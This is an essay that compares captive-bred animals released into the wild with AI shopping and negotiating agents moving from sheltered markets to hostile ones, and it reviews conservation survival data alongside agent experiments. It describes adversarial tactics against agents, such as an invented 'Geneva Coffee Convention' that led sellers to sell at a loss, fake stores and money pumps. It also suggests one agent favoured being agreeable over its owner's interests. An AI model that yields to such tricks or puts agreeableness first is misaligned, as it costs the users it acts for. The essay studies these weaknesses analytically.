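# Captive-bred animals after release and AI agents leaving protected markets

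## What the comparison between released animals and AI agents claims

Conservation programmes breed endangered animals in captivity and release some into the wild, where many soon die. In December 2016, a project in Hawaii released five captive-raised ʻalalā, the islands' native crow. Three died, and hawks probably killed two of them, according to *ʻAlalā Reintroduction Project Planning Further Releases After Recent Challenges* (2017), a notice from Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources.

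An AI agent is a system, here usually one built on a language model, that acts for a user, for example by searching, negotiating and paying. Agents fail in different ways from released animals. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues report experiments at Microsoft in which selling agents sold coffee beans for half of what the beans were worth to them, after a buyer invented a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2 a bean.

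The comparison is about how the animal and the agent are raised. Keepers shield a captive animal from predators, hunger and disease. Developers may likewise build and test an agent among honest counterparties, with refunds and platform rules to limit the damage from its mistakes. If shelter leaves the animal without defences, perhaps it does the same to the agent, which will then do badly against a hostile counterparty, meaning a trading partner who deliberately looks for an agent's mistakes and exploits them.

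### Why programmes release captive-bred animals

Translocation is the deliberate movement and release of wild-caught or captive-bred animals for conservation. Reintroduction is a translocation that returns animals to a place where their species used to live, to re-establish a wild population. *Guidelines for Reintroductions and Other Conservation Translocations* (2013), from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), distinguishes reintroduction from reinforcement, which adds animals to an existing population. The Hawaiian project had no wild population to reinforce, because the last wild ʻalalā had disappeared around 2002. Its members identified this as a difficulty in itself, because the freed birds had no experienced crows to join.

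Griffin, Blumstein and Evans (2000) reported in *Training Captive-Bred or Translocated Animals to Avoid Predators* that most projects to release such animals had failed, and that predation was a principal cause.

Captive-bred animals, those born and raised in human care, are often a programme's second choice. A study of carnivores covered by National Geographic (2008) suggested that projects using wild-caught mammals are more likely to succeed, but Jule, one of its researchers, pointed out that too few animals remain in the wild to move. Where a species has vanished from the wild, breeding programmes have to supply the animals, as Young (2026) notes in *Determining the Feasibility of a Habituation Assessment in Managed Red Wolves*. In *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté*, Moseby, Blumstein and Letnic (2015) describe programmes that use a third source, predator-free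 islands and fenced reserves, which matters later for the comparison with markets. Animals there may live largely wild lives, but without foxes and cats.

Captivity supplies food, safety and veterinary care. The ʻalalā awaiting the next release lived in a flight aviary, where staff checked and fed them every day. These comforts have side effects. *Study shows the cost of captivity*, an Australian National University summary of a review, reports that captive-bred lions develop weaker jaws on soft food and that some captive butterflies forget how to migrate. Contact with keepers may also make an animal less wary. For Young's pilot study, staff at the North Carolina Zoo scored 23 red wolves on how near a person could come before the wolf fled, how it reacted when people entered the enclosure, and whether it would eat in front of them. The wolves fell into a human-avoidant and a human-tolerant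 group, and older wolves were more likely to be tolerant. This is consistent with tolerance building up over years of care, but an association with age among 23 animals is weak evidence.

Biologists call an animal naive when it lacks an effective defence against a threat because it, or its ancestors, never met that threat. Moseby and colleagues call the first form ontogenetic naivety and the second evolutionary naivety. The missing defence is usually antipredator behaviour, which is anything an animal does to detect, avoid or escape predators. A captive-bred crow may lack it because it has no experience of the hawk, though both are native to Hawaii. An Australian marsupial may lack it towards foxes and cats because European settlers introduced both predators.

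An animal can be naive even after people have tried to teach it. The Hawaiian project trains every candidate to avoid predators before release, and it began improving that training after the deaths.

### What an agent does in a market, and what shields it

AI agents may buy or recommend goods for consumers, set prices for sellers, and bargain for either (Hadfield and Koh, *An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025). They do much of this at their own discretion. In an example from PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), a person who asks for a vacation under $3,000 has approved little beyond a budget. The agent still has to pick a seller, judge whether the offer is genuine, accept the terms and pay. In April 2026, Fortune still described adoption as relatively limited. By late November, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store this Black Friday*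 referred to millions of Americans who have such agents make purchases for them.

A protected market is one whose rules, vetting, refunds or friendly participants shield an agent from exploitation or from the resulting losses. Preventing exploitation and shielding an agent from its losses are rather different kinds of help.

Some protections keep hostile counterparties away. Platforms can vet sellers and screen for fraud, and the other participants in a trial or pilot scheme may be cooperative. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of licensing agents and confining them to approved platforms. The simulated marketplace in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) also uses reputation and warrants (guarantees that sellers put behind their claims) to build trust. An agent with protections like these does real work while being kept away from hostile counterparties, much as a marsupial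 in a fenced reserve is kept away from predators.

Other protections, such as refunds and spending limits, let the bad deal happen but reduce the loss. American Express has announced that it will cover eligible customers for a registered agent's errors if the customer authorised the agent and the agent sent the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent (*The next generation of commerce*). The open standard that PYMNTS describes falls between the two kinds of protection, because it records the terms an agent agreed to and halts riskier choices until a person approves them.

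A refund leaves a record of the agent's mistake, which a developer can use for training. But when a platform blocks a dishonest seller, the agent makes no mistake and nobody learns how it would have behaved.

Protection for shopping agents is patchy in practice. According to Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026), banks tend to treat an agent's purchase as authorised by the user, and American Express is the only card provider that covers incorrect purchases by AI. The article reports a security executive's advice to give the agent its own account with a limited balance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol keeps records that help to settle disputes, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that it does not help when an agent buys something the user did not approve. So the argument probably fits agents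 in test environments and closed platforms better than those already operating on the open web.

### The premises

The argument has three premises:

1. Protection removes the cost of lacking a defence.
2. Animals and agents do not acquire defences that they do not need, or they lose the ones they had.
3. Deployment outside the protected setting restores the cost.

So sheltered agents fail when they leave.

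Nobody appears to have published this comparison at length, but its parts exist separately, mostly in work by biologists. Moseby and colleagues make nearly the whole argument about fenced reserves, where they say excluding predators keeps prey safe but makes their naivety worse. They attribute the loss of wariness to relaxed selection, the weakening or removal of a pressure that used to keep a trait in a population. Vigilance takes time away from other activities and has no benefit once the predators are gone, so it may fade quickly. The closest statement about AI is in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), which argues that an agent trained where cooperation is advantageous is more likely to learn cooperative dispositions. It also finds that researchers have given little thought to how pressures specific to interactions among several agents select for particular traits. It does not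 mention captive breeding.

Protection removes the losses caused by a missing defence almost by definition, since a market in which exploited agents bear their full losses would not count as protected. Only the share of the losses it removes can be measured. For example, a refund that takes a long dispute to obtain removes only part of the loss.

The claim that unneeded defences go unlearned or disappear is empirical, and most of the argument depends on it. It also conflates two processes, learning within one lifetime and change across generations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The coffee experiment gives some support for the claim about AI agents. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer valued it at $8, so any price in between left both better off. Huang and colleagues had the model GPT-5 play both sides for 1,000 rounds without special tactics, and every deal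 fell inside that range. They then gave the buyer thousands of odd strategies that a model had generated from Wikipedia articles. GPT-5 as seller now took a loss in 0.5% of interactions, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2%, and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. The models had resisted familiar bargaining tricks, which are common in training data, but the researchers suggest they had no learned response to the strange ones.

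This explanation fits the premise, but the experiment did not test it. Testing it would require two versions of the same model, one developed among friendly counterparties and one among hostile ones. The experiment does establish that there was no sign of the weakness during a thousand peaceful rounds.

Whether deployment brings back the harm is also an empirical question that depends on where the agent goes. An agent that moves between vetted platforms may never encounter the threat, but one that shops across the open web very likely will. CBS News reports that scammers use AI to make convincing copies of real stores, and that shopping agents often cannot tell the difference.

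The premises together do not establish the conclusion. They show that the market did not teach the agent a defence, but the agent may have learned one elsewhere, since language models are trained on a great deal of text about swindlers before they trade. Moseby and colleagues discuss a related idea from biology, the multipredator hypothesis, which is that prey living with some predators should keep their responses to others, including ones that have gone. A partly sheltered agent might similarly keep its defences.

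### Three strengths of conclusion

"Fail" is a loose word, and the argument looks quite different depending on what it means.

On the mildest reading, sheltered agents do worse at first than agents with experience of hostile counterparties, but they may recover. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that hawks killed six of 22 captive-bred Puerto Rican parrots within a week of their release in 2006, yet after further releases a hundred or more wild parrots were thriving in the same forest. The ʻalalā fared worse. Civil Beat (2021) counted five survivors among the 30 birds released from 2016 on. Both projects had bad first weeks, which did not determine how either would turn out.

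A stronger claim is that sheltered agents fail so often that nobody should deploy them without continued protection. Supporting this claim requires data that the argument's premises do not contain on how often an agent meets a hostile counterparty, how often it then loses, and how much. It also requires a comparison group. Animals die after release partly because they do not know the site, which would also trouble a wild-born animal in a strange place. The AI figures lack a comparison group too. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine models went on 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. That rate is high, but it does not show whether shelter was the cause. Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, so not all current agents share this failure.

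The strongest conclusion does not follow from the premises at all. It is that sheltered agents cannot be prepared in advance, so hardening (training or testing an agent against attacks before deployment) is bound to disappoint. Agents that never learned a defence because they never needed it may still be able to learn it through training. Houbara bustards that met live predators before release survived better afterwards, which is at least one animal case against the conclusion. Moseby and colleagues cite that case but are doubtful about most training in captivity, and would rather expose prey to controlled numbers of real predators in the field.

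### Coherence

An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit together, so that no series of trades it accepts is certain to leave it worse off. Hostile counterparties could exploit an incoherent agent, for instance with a money pump, and protection removes this one source of pressure to be coherent.

Honest traders have no reason to look for such a flaw, so an incoherent agent could do ordinary business with them for years without trouble. But coherence is only one defence, because an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can still pay a fake shop that looks real.

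The agent's false belief in the invented treaty cannot by itself explain its loss in the coffee sale. A real treaty would have limited the price but would not have required the agent to sell, so an agent that valued its beans at $4 should have kept them. Perhaps the agent gave weight to being agreeable as well as to its stated valuation, in which case the problem lies in its actual goals.

Hadfield and Koh regard the evidence on current models as insufficient to show how much incoherence there is to punish. They cite experiments in which language models behaved consistently with expected utility maximisation, choosing as if they weighed the value of each outcome by its probability. They also cite work that disputes whether the models have stable preferences at all.

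## How captive-bred animals fare after release

Zoologists had long suspected that captive-bred animals do worse in the wild than wild-caught ones. Jule, Leaver and Lea measured the difference in *The effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores* (2008). They reviewed 45 projects from 1990 to 2005 that had released 17 species, including tigers, wolves, lynx and otters. They looked at whether each animal survived the monitoring period, which lasted 6 to 18 months. Earlier reviewers had judged whether whole projects succeeded, a measure Jule calls subjective in Current Conservation's *Revisiting the effects of captive experience on reintroduction survival in carnivores*.

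About 32% of 983 captive-bred carnivores survived after release, compared with 53% of 1,169 wild-caught ones, according to Conservation Evidence's *Release captive-bred individuals to re-establish or boost populations in native range*, a digest of field studies.

### How much of the loss comes from captivity

After release, 68% of the captive-bred animals died, as did 47% of the wild-caught ones, even though the wild-caught animals had grown up finding food and avoiding danger. Being moved and released is evidently dangerous in itself. Only the difference, 21 percentage points, can be attributed to captive origin. If the captive-bred animals had died at the wild-caught rate, 47 of every 68 deaths would still have happened, so captivity accounts for about three in ten of their deaths.

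Even the 47% includes some deaths that would have happened without the move, because some wild animals die every year. Among wild-born marmots that researchers tracked on Vancouver Island without moving them, about 15% died each year. Jule and colleagues had no similar group of unmoved animals for comparison.

Anyone measuring how much a protected market harms an AI agent's later performance would similarly have to subtract any money the agent lost simply because the new market was unfamiliar.

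The 21-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of captivity either. The captive-bred animals came from 20 reintroductions and the wild-caught ones from 29, so the groups also differed in species, site and release method. Where a programme uses captive stock because the species has vanished, the release site may still be unusually dangerous. Monitoring animals for 18 months will also record more deaths than stopping at six. These differences could make the harm from captivity look larger or smaller than it is.

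Releasing both kinds of animal at the same place removes much of the problem. Conservation Evidence describes three such releases:

| Release | Captive-bred survivors | Wild-caught survivors | Time after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift foxes, Alberta | at least 2 of 27 (7%) | 12 of 28 (43%) | 9 months |
| European otters, Sweden | 42% (25 released) | 79% (11 released) | 1 year |
| Apennine chamois, Italy | 7 of 8 (88%) | 7 of 8 (88%) | 5 months |

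The fox and otter gaps are 36 and 37 points, well above the 21 in the 2008 review, so the review's mixture of species and sites did not necessarily exaggerate the effect. The chamois, a mountain goat-antelope, showed no gap, but eight animals in each group are far too few to rule out a moderate one. The captive chamois also came from large enclosures inside national parks.

The captive-bred otters all descended from two females, so a family weakness could partly explain why they fared poorly. Those released within 48 days of leaving their mothers had a survival rate of 80%, compared with 13% for those released after 49 to 98 days. That difference is larger than the one between captive-bred and wild-caught otters. With 25 animals, it could be partly due to chance, but it suggests that the "captive-bred" group includes animals with very different upbringings.

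### What kills them

*Captive carnivores not up to wild living* (2008), the University of Exeter's announcement of the 2008 review's results, reports that people caused over half the deaths, for example through shootings and car accidents. People killed captive-bred animals more often than wild-caught ones, and Jule told Discover's *Recall of the Wild* that captive-bred animals have less fear of people and of new things. Captive-bred animals were also more prone to starvation and disease. *Most Captive-Born Predators Die If Released* (Owen, 2008) reports that people shot, poisoned and trapped released African wild dogs, and that lions attacked them. Some survivors had social problems. Male otters and swift foxes were less likely to mate, which a survival rate does not measure.

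Deaths caused by people depend partly on where animals are released. Illegal killing was the main cause of death among the translocated lynx in *Multidisciplinary monitoring and stakeholder engagement support large carnivore restoration in human‐dominated landscape*, but it is also common in other European lynx populations. An animal that was shot was therefore not necessarily naive.

Among smaller species, predators are more often the cause of death. Of 79 captive-bred black-footed ferrets that researchers followed in South Dakota, 26 died within two weeks, and native predators, mostly great horned owls and coyotes, killed 24 of them. On the Estonian island of Hiiumaa, predators caused three-quarters of the deaths among released European mink.

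### Newer figures for large carnivores

Survival seems to have improved since Jule's review. *Evaluating the performance of conservation translocations in large carnivores across the world* (Thomas, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2023) covers 297 animals that 33 projects moved between 2007 and 2021. It counts a release as successful if the animal was still living in the wild after six months. By that standard, releases succeeded for 64% of captive-bred animals and 70% of wild-born ones.

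Thomas and colleagues point out that the captive-bred rate had doubled from 32%. Some of the increase is probably real, but the two reviews used different criteria. The shortest monitoring period in the older review was six months, and six of its 17 species were below the 15 kg minimum that Thomas and colleagues set.

The narrow six-point gap may also be misleading. After adjusting for age, sex, fencing and release method, the paper reports a coefficient of −1.54 for captive origin on the log-odds scale. It describes this as cutting the odds of success by a factor of 1.5, but that appears to treat the coefficient as an odds ratio. A coefficient of −1.54 means that a captive-bred animal had about a fifth of the odds of an otherwise similar wild-born one (e^−1.54 ≈ 0.21). The estimate is very imprecise, and the data fit anything from a twentieth of the odds to almost no difference. The raw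 gap may be small partly because captive-bred carnivores more often got a soft release, which was associated with much better survival.

### Released animals against wild residents

*The fitness consequences of wildlife conservation translocations* (Gross, Wilson and Wolak, 2023) compared translocated animals with wild residents of the same species, which neither carnivore review did. It drew 821 comparisons from 171 studies, covering 101 species in nine animal classes, from bivalves to mammals. Survival was the most common measure, and the others were reproduction, growth, body condition and movement.

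Each result was expressed as an odds ratio, where 1 means that the released animals did as well as the residents and lower values mean that they did worse. The average was 0.36, with a 95% credible interval from 0.16 to 0.66. For example, if 80% of residents survive a year, their odds of survival are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.36 gives odds of 1.44 to 1, so about 59% of the released animals would survive the year.

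The direction of this result is more certain than its size. When Gross and colleagues removed 56 outlying comparisons, the interval widened to include no difference. They kept the outliers in the main analysis because they had checked them and found no errors. One test also gave some evidence of publication bias, though a second suggested that few results were missing.

More surprisingly, animals of captive and wild origin fell short of the residents by similar amounts, and the number of generations in captivity had little effect. In comparisons of body condition, wild-caught animals did worst, with an odds ratio of 0.07, compared with 0.23 for captive-bred animals and 0.55 for animals that had wild parents and had spent only part of their lives in captivity.

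This analysis is rather different from that of Jule and colleagues, so the apparent contradiction between them may not be a real one. Fish and reptiles made up two-thirds of the 821 comparisons, and mammals only 91. Many studies described their animals' origins poorly, so Gross and colleagues may have misclassified some. In fisheries, some of the supposedly wild residents may have had hatchery ancestors, which would make captivity appear less harmful. Most of the contrast between captive and wild origin also comes from comparing different studies. For foxes and otters, the side-by-side releases are better evidence.

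Surveys of whole projects disagree on whether the source of the animals affects success. In *Avian and Mammalian Translocations*, Wolf and colleagues found no significant link, while a later survey, *Use of wild caught individuals as a key factor for success*, found that wild-caught animals did better. The most defensible reading is that translocation usually does animals some harm, and that captive rearing adds to it in some species, perhaps greatly in those that hunt.

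Enrichment did matter in the analysis by Gross and colleagues. Translocated animals that had received some kind of enrichment had an odds ratio of 0.75 against residents, compared with 0.06 for those that had received none. Both estimates are extremely uncertain, and the interval for the first runs from 0.008 to 9.36. Enrichment here includes pre-release training, food at the release site and even a shorter stay in captivity, so it is unclear which of these helps.

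### Why success rates run from 26% to 67%

Reviews that score whole translocations rather than individual animals report very different success rates. Wolf and colleagues found 67% in 1996, and Fischer and Lindenmayer found 26% in *An assessment of the published results of animal relocations* (2000). Thomas and colleagues list two more recent reviews, which found 47% and 56%.

Much of the spread comes from how studies define success. Wolf and colleagues were interested in self-sustaining populations, whereas others accept survival for a fixed period. Animals can survive that long without establishing a population. Gross and colleagues cite a study of desert tortoises in which translocated animals survived as well as residents for four years, yet the translocated males fathered none of the 92 offspring whose paternity the researchers could establish. A project can also establish a population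 even if most of the released animals die, provided the survivors breed.

A review's average also depends on which species and period it covers. In Wolf's survey, native game species did better than other species, and mammals did better than birds. Some reviewers relied on published papers, and others on questionnaires sent to programme managers, who may rate their own projects too favourably.

The success rate of releases depends on how projects with unknown outcomes are counted. *Recruitment of Captive‐Reared Florida Grasshopper Sparrows After Translocation* cites a 2019 review in which 54% of published studies reported that the animals had established themselves, 21% reported failure and 25% had no known outcome. The success rate is 54% if the unknown cases count as failures, 72% if they are left out and 79% if they count as successes.

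Fischer and Lindenmayer called for agreed criteria, and *Lessons from a century of conservation translocations* (2020) partly provides them by applying one set of categories, together with population growth rates, to 514 translocations of land vertebrates. Papers on single programmes still report very different results. Of 54 red-cockaded woodpeckers moved to Avon Park, 38 established themselves and 34 of those nested, according to *Translocations contribute to population rescue in an imperiled woodpecker*. *Conservation and Captive Breeding of the Asian Houbara Bustard (Chlamydotis macqueenii)* describes the survival of captive-bred houbara bustards as often too low to offset losses from hunting.

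### The gazelles that did well

Captive-bred animals sometimes survive well after release. Between 1991 and 1993, a Saudi project released 71 captive-bred mountain gazelles into the Hawtah reserve. Between 69% and 73% of them survived a year, and nearly 60% survived two. *Population growth of mountain gazelles Gazella gazella reintroduced to central Arabia* (Dunham, 1997) found that their death rate was within the normal range for adult wild ungulates (hoofed mammals). By the end of 1994, the population had reached about 165.

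Diet probably helped, because a grazing animal does not have to learn to hunt. Other plant-eaters have also done well. In China, 82 captive-bred Père David's deer grew into a population of 325, and captive-bred Arabian oryx females lived 11 or 12 years after release in another Saudi reserve. But some plant-eaters do badly: when a South African project released ten captive-bred oribi, also a small antelope, six died within a month and only one lived in the wild for more than two years.

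Neither safety from predators nor the protection of a herd explains well how the gazelles fared. Wolves and feral dogs killed some of them. Wolves took more of the older animals, and 54% of the gazelles released when over three years old died within 54 weeks, compared with 19% of the younger ones. The gazelles lived in small groups, which averaged about two animals in 1994.

A better explanation may be that the main threat, hunting, was missing at first. Hunters had wiped out the original gazelles but seem to have left the new ones alone for the first few years. In 1996 the reserve's managers built a fence without properly consulting local people, who destroyed it, and rangers found the first poached gazelle that November. *Status of a reintroduced population of mountain gazelles Gazella gazella* (Dunham, 2001) reports that the minimum count in the main valley system fell from 103 in 1994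 to 37 in 1998, probably because of poaching. *Twenty years of monitoring a re-introduced population of Mountain Gazelles* (Wronski, Alageel and colleagues, 2012) describes what is apparently the same population levelling off at 60 to 80 animals, limited by drought and competition with livestock.

The good early years therefore said little about how the gazelles would cope with hunters.

### When the deaths happen

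Deaths are concentrated in the first weeks after release. In the Saudi release, 13% of the gazelles died in the first month. Those that survived it had an annual survival rate of 78%, equivalent to about 2% dying each month, so the death rate in the first month was about six times as high as in later months. If the first month's death rate had continued, only 19% would have survived the year.

Other species show the same pattern over different periods. *Survival movements and habitat use* (2021) followed captive-bred dusky gopher frogs for up to 24 days; 76% survived, and none died after day 14. Madden, Hall and Whiteside (2018), in *Why do many pheasants released in the UK die*, found that losses of reared pheasants are usually heaviest in the first few weeks. One Irish release pen lost 48% of its birds within ten days of their release. These early losses are another reason to check the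 period before comparing survival rates, since the frogs' 76% covers less than a month and the gazelles' 69–73% covers a year.

Some of the survivors have probably learned to look after themselves, but the death rate would fall even if none had, because the most vulnerable animals die first. Suppose half the animals in a group have a 30% chance of dying each month and the other half have a 2% chance. In the first month, 16% of the group die. After six months, most of the vulnerable animals are gone and the monthly rate is down to about 5%, although no individual has become safer. The early danger may also come from the move itself, and pass once the animals have recovered from the journey and found food and shelter.

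It is hard to tell whether released animals have learned or the less cautious ones have died. By 1998 the gazelles in the unfenced valley ran up the slopes when disturbed and probably came down to feed at night, which they had rarely needed to do in 1994. They may have learned to fear people, or poachers may have shot the bolder ones. Similarly, if losses among AI agents fell while operators were withdrawing the ones that lost the most money, the fall would not show that the agents had learned. To detect learning, a researcher has to test the same individuals at release and again later.

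Captive-bred animals that survive the initial period after release do not always later survive as well as wild-born ones. At one British site, reared pheasants that had lived through the shooting season had a 41% chance of surviving from February to May, compared with 65% for wild-born birds.

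## Skills that captive animals never learn

Animals learn some of their defences, so one that grows up in safety may lack them even if its genes match those of its wild relatives. It may also not have learned how to find food or live with others of its kind. One premise of the comparison with AI agents is that shelter prevents this sort of learning. Releases of captive parrots and monkeys broadly support this premise, but in several cases the animals had lacked experienced adults as well as exposure to danger, and the lack of adults may have mattered more.

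### Naivety from upbringing and from ancestry

When people returned wolves to Yellowstone National Park, the elk had no experience of wolves, but their ancestors had. The elk soon became wary. Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, call this a recoverable template, an inherited ability to recognise predators that stays unused until some experience activates it. For a cow elk, that experience may be losing a calf.

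The kakapo, a parrot from New Zealand, is vulnerable to predators for a different reason. Its ancestors lived without mammalian predators, and it is flightless, nests on the ground, and gives mating calls that are easy to locate. A kakapo that survives a stoat attack may learn something from it, but it will still be unable to fly away from predators.

The elk were naive only because of how they were raised. Experience can correct that kind of naivety if the animal survives long enough to learn. It helps much less with inherited naivety, like the kakapo's, because the animal may lack the body or instincts it needs to defend itself.

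An animal can lack both learned and inherited defences against a predator. A captive-bred Australian marsupial that meets a fox has no experience of predators, and its ancestors met foxes only recently. Captive populations may also lose inherited defences over generations, so it is hard to separate the effects of upbringing from those of ancestry in animals whose families have lived in zoos for decades.

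### Three levels of naivety

In 2007 the ecologists Banks and Dickman distinguished three levels of naivety towards introduced predators. Moseby and colleagues summarise these levels, which also help to describe what goes wrong with captive-bred animals.

At level 1, the prey does not recognise the predator. Northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, lost their defensive response to dingoes after 13 generations on an island without predators, as Arbon, Boogert and colleagues (2025) report in *The flexibility of social learning and its conservation implications in mammals*.

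At level 2, the prey recognises the predator but responds in the wrong way. Thick-billed parrots, from the mountain pine forests of Mexico, depend heavily on flocking for safety from hawks. *Thick-billed Parrot Releases in Arizona* (Snyder, Koenig and colleagues, 1994) describes ten captive-bred parrots that mostly scattered after release, alone or in small groups that soon broke up. While caged, these birds could watch experienced parrots react with alarm when raptors flew over. They may well have known that hawks were dangerous, though nobody tested this.

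At level 3, the prey recognises the predator and responds appropriately, but the predator is too good a hunter. According to What Works in Conservation's *Captive breeding, rearing and releases (ex situ conservation)* (2017), a Finnish study found that hand-reared grey partridges took off less effectively than wild-caught ones, which could make them easier to catch. Captivity can cause this kind of failure even in an animal that knows what to do. After being caged, some wild-caught parrots lacked the stamina to follow a wild flock for several kilometres, although they usually regained it in three or four days.

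A programme that targets the wrong level could waste its effort. Teaching a partridge to recognise foxes will not help if the bird already recognises them but is slow to take off. A carcass seldom shows which level failed, since a hawk might have caught the bird after a failure at any of the three.

### Parrots without a flock

Between 1986 and 1993, Snyder's team released 88 thick-billed parrots in the Chiricahua Mountains of Arizona, where hunters had probably wiped out the species. Most were wild-caught birds confiscated from smugglers. The other 23 were bred in captivity, 16 of them raised by their parents and seven by hand.

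| Origin of the parrots | Releases | Survived one month | Survived two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-caught as adults | 65 | 72% | 67% |
| Wild-caught as juveniles | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Captive-bred, reared by parents | 16 | 13% | 6% |
| Captive-bred, reared by hand | 7 | 0% | 0% |

Although the figure for hand-reared birds is zero, the team rescued all seven. What Works in Conservation reports incorrectly that they all died within a month. Six of them had spent six months practising on pine cones and living alongside wild-caught parrots. After their release in October 1987, none of the six flocked, fed on wild cones or returned to the cages for food, and none kept a normal watch for predators. Two days later they were heading off in different directions, so the team carried food trays out to them and caught them. The seventh bird ignored the wild flock it was released into, and the team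 recaptured it too. Snyder and colleagues counted the six as probable deaths because they forecast, reasonably, that the birds would have starved.

The parent-reared birds did only a little better. Six of them went straight into wild flocks, and the wild birds tried to join them, but every association broke up within a day. All six had become skilled at opening cones on cut branches in their cages, yet the team saw only two of them feed on their first day after release. They seemed not to know what kind of place to search for food. Their parents had not taught them this, presumably because the parents were caged too.

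Three other parent-reared birds stayed near the release cages, where the team had left food, and after about a week they were roosting with five wild-caught parrots. A goshawk then found the group and killed all three captive-bred birds and one of the wild-caught ones.

Hand-rearing does not always have such effects. In other programmes, hand-reared takahe (flightless birds from New Zealand) survived as well as wild-reared ones, and hand-reared Andean condors survived about as well as parent-reared ones. Thick-billed parrots may be especially hard to release successfully. Wild fledglings need four or five months to become competent at removing and opening cones, and Snyder and colleagues thought that captive-bred birds would do substantially better in a place with fewer predators.

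### Golden lion tamarins

In 1984 a Brazilian and American project released 14 captive-born golden lion tamarins, which are small orange monkeys, into their native Atlantic Forest in Brazil. Seven died and the project removed two, according to a summary of *Captive-born lion tamarins released into the wild*. Five were left after eight months, according to *Brazilian monkeys offer lessons on how to return species to the wild* in Science News Explores.

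Benjamin Beck, a psychologist who worked on the project, writes in *How scientists helped zoo-born golden lion tamarins survive in the wild* that the zoo-born animals at first failed to find enough food, avoid predators, find their way through the forest or choose safe places to sleep. In *Behavioral Implications of Enrichment for Golden Lion Tamarins*, Sanders and Fernandez (2022) suggest poor foraging and poor movement through the trees as possible reasons for zoo-born tamarins' low survival. The project trained some groups to find food, climb and avoid predators.

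By 1991, 29 of 85 captive-bred tamarins (34%) and four of six wild-born ones were still alive, according to a summary of Beck, Dietz and colleagues (1991), *Losses and reproduction of reintroduced golden lion tamarins Leontopithecus rosalia*. Poachers had taken the six wild-born tamarins from the forest, and the animals had lived in private homes until the authorities confiscated them. The wild-born tamarins nonetheless learned to live without supplied food, which the captive-born animals never did. Six animals are too few to compare survival rates reliably, but this difference in independence is what one would expect if the wild-born tamarins had learned basic skills before their capture.

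Predators killed only six of the 58 released tamarins lost in those years. Many starved, and others died of snake bites or bee stings. A lack of defences against predators therefore explains few of the losses.

Later groups of zoo-born golden lion tamarins also struggled to overcome the effects of growing up in cages. The project let some of them roam free in American parks for a few months before they went to Brazil, but they did no better than the others. About two-thirds of the captive-born animals sent between 1984 and 2000 died within two years. Intensive care after release improved two-year survival, according to IUCN's *Re-introduction and translocation of golden lion tamarins, Atlantic Coastal Forest, Brazil* (2010). Staff provided artificial shelters and large amounts of food, treated sick animals, chased off predators and rescued tamarins that got lost. This kept the animals alive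 long enough to breed, mostly by making up for skills they still lacked.

Their offspring did much better. Of 57 infants born by 1991, 38 survived, and predators killed none of them. Some of the infants were born late in the period and had faced the forest's dangers only briefly, which inflates the survival rate. IUCN avoided this problem by comparing survival over a fixed two years, and the offspring still did better.

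It is unclear how the offspring learned, since their parents were poor models. Beck thinks they worked out much of it themselves because they were young and growing up in a real forest, and then served as skilled models for their own young. He calls most of this account educated guesses. He also describes a captive-born female that did well after the project paired her with a wild-born mate. She may have copied him, but this was a single pair. By 2023 a census counted 4,800 wild tamarins, more than 2,500 of them descended from the released animals.

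### How captive honeyeaters lost their song

The regent honeyeater is an Australian songbird with perhaps fewer than 250 adults left in the wild. Young males learn their song from older ones. *Conserving avian vocal culture* (Crates, Appleby and colleagues, 2025) reviews findings that Crates and others published in 2021. About 12% of wild males had learned the songs of other species, probably because no older male of their own species lived close enough to copy. Males with unusual songs were less likely to have a mate, and those with a mate were less likely to start a nest. Their songs may not be the only cause, because these males tend to live where females are scarce.

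In zoos, the species' normal song disappeared altogether. The breeding programme began in 1995 with nestlings too young to have learned it. Keepers then moved each year's young males into shared aviaries at about a month old, partly because fathers become aggressive before they nest again. The young birds copied one another, and as adults they sang something like the babbling of juveniles. The song was lost because the programme started without adults who knew it and then separated young males from older ones, not because the zoos had no predators.

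Skills that animals learn by example can vanish much faster than inherited ones. Parents pass on the genes for a defence even if they never use it, but young animals learn a song or a way of opening pine cones only if they spend time with older ones that do it. If a single generation grows up apart from those older animals, its own young may live among many adults and still have none to copy, so breeding more animals increases the population without restoring the skill.

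A population sometimes recovers skills it has lost. In one experiment, zebra finches whose founders had grown up without adult tutors developed a normal wild song within four generations. The tamarins' offspring may have recovered foraging skills in a similar way. The captive honeyeaters had not recovered the wild song after 25 years, though untutored birds in the latest study sang somewhat more like wild birds than earlier zoo birds had.

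*Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes the first restoration of a wild song within a working conservation programme. At the start, only two males in the zoo population sang the song then typical of wild birds in the Blue Mountains. Over three breeding seasons from 2020, the researchers tried several ways of teaching it to young males.

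| Teaching method | Young males in each group | Learned the wild song? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | No |
| Recordings | 9 | No |
| One adult | 13 | No |
| Recordings | 4–5 | No |
| One adult and recordings | 4–5 | Yes |
| Two adults | 4–5 | Yes |

A "yes" means that statistical tests on nine acoustic measures did not distinguish the group's songs from recordings of wild birds. Some successful pupils became tutors in the third season. By the end, 32 males, or 42% of those in the zoo population, sang the wild song.

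Recordings alone evidently did not work, even in small groups. The reason one adult failed with 13 juveniles is less clear. The practising juveniles overwhelmed him and often sang to each other instead. But he also arrived after the oldest had spent two and a half months without a tutor, so Appleby and colleagues cannot separate the effect of crowding from that of delay.

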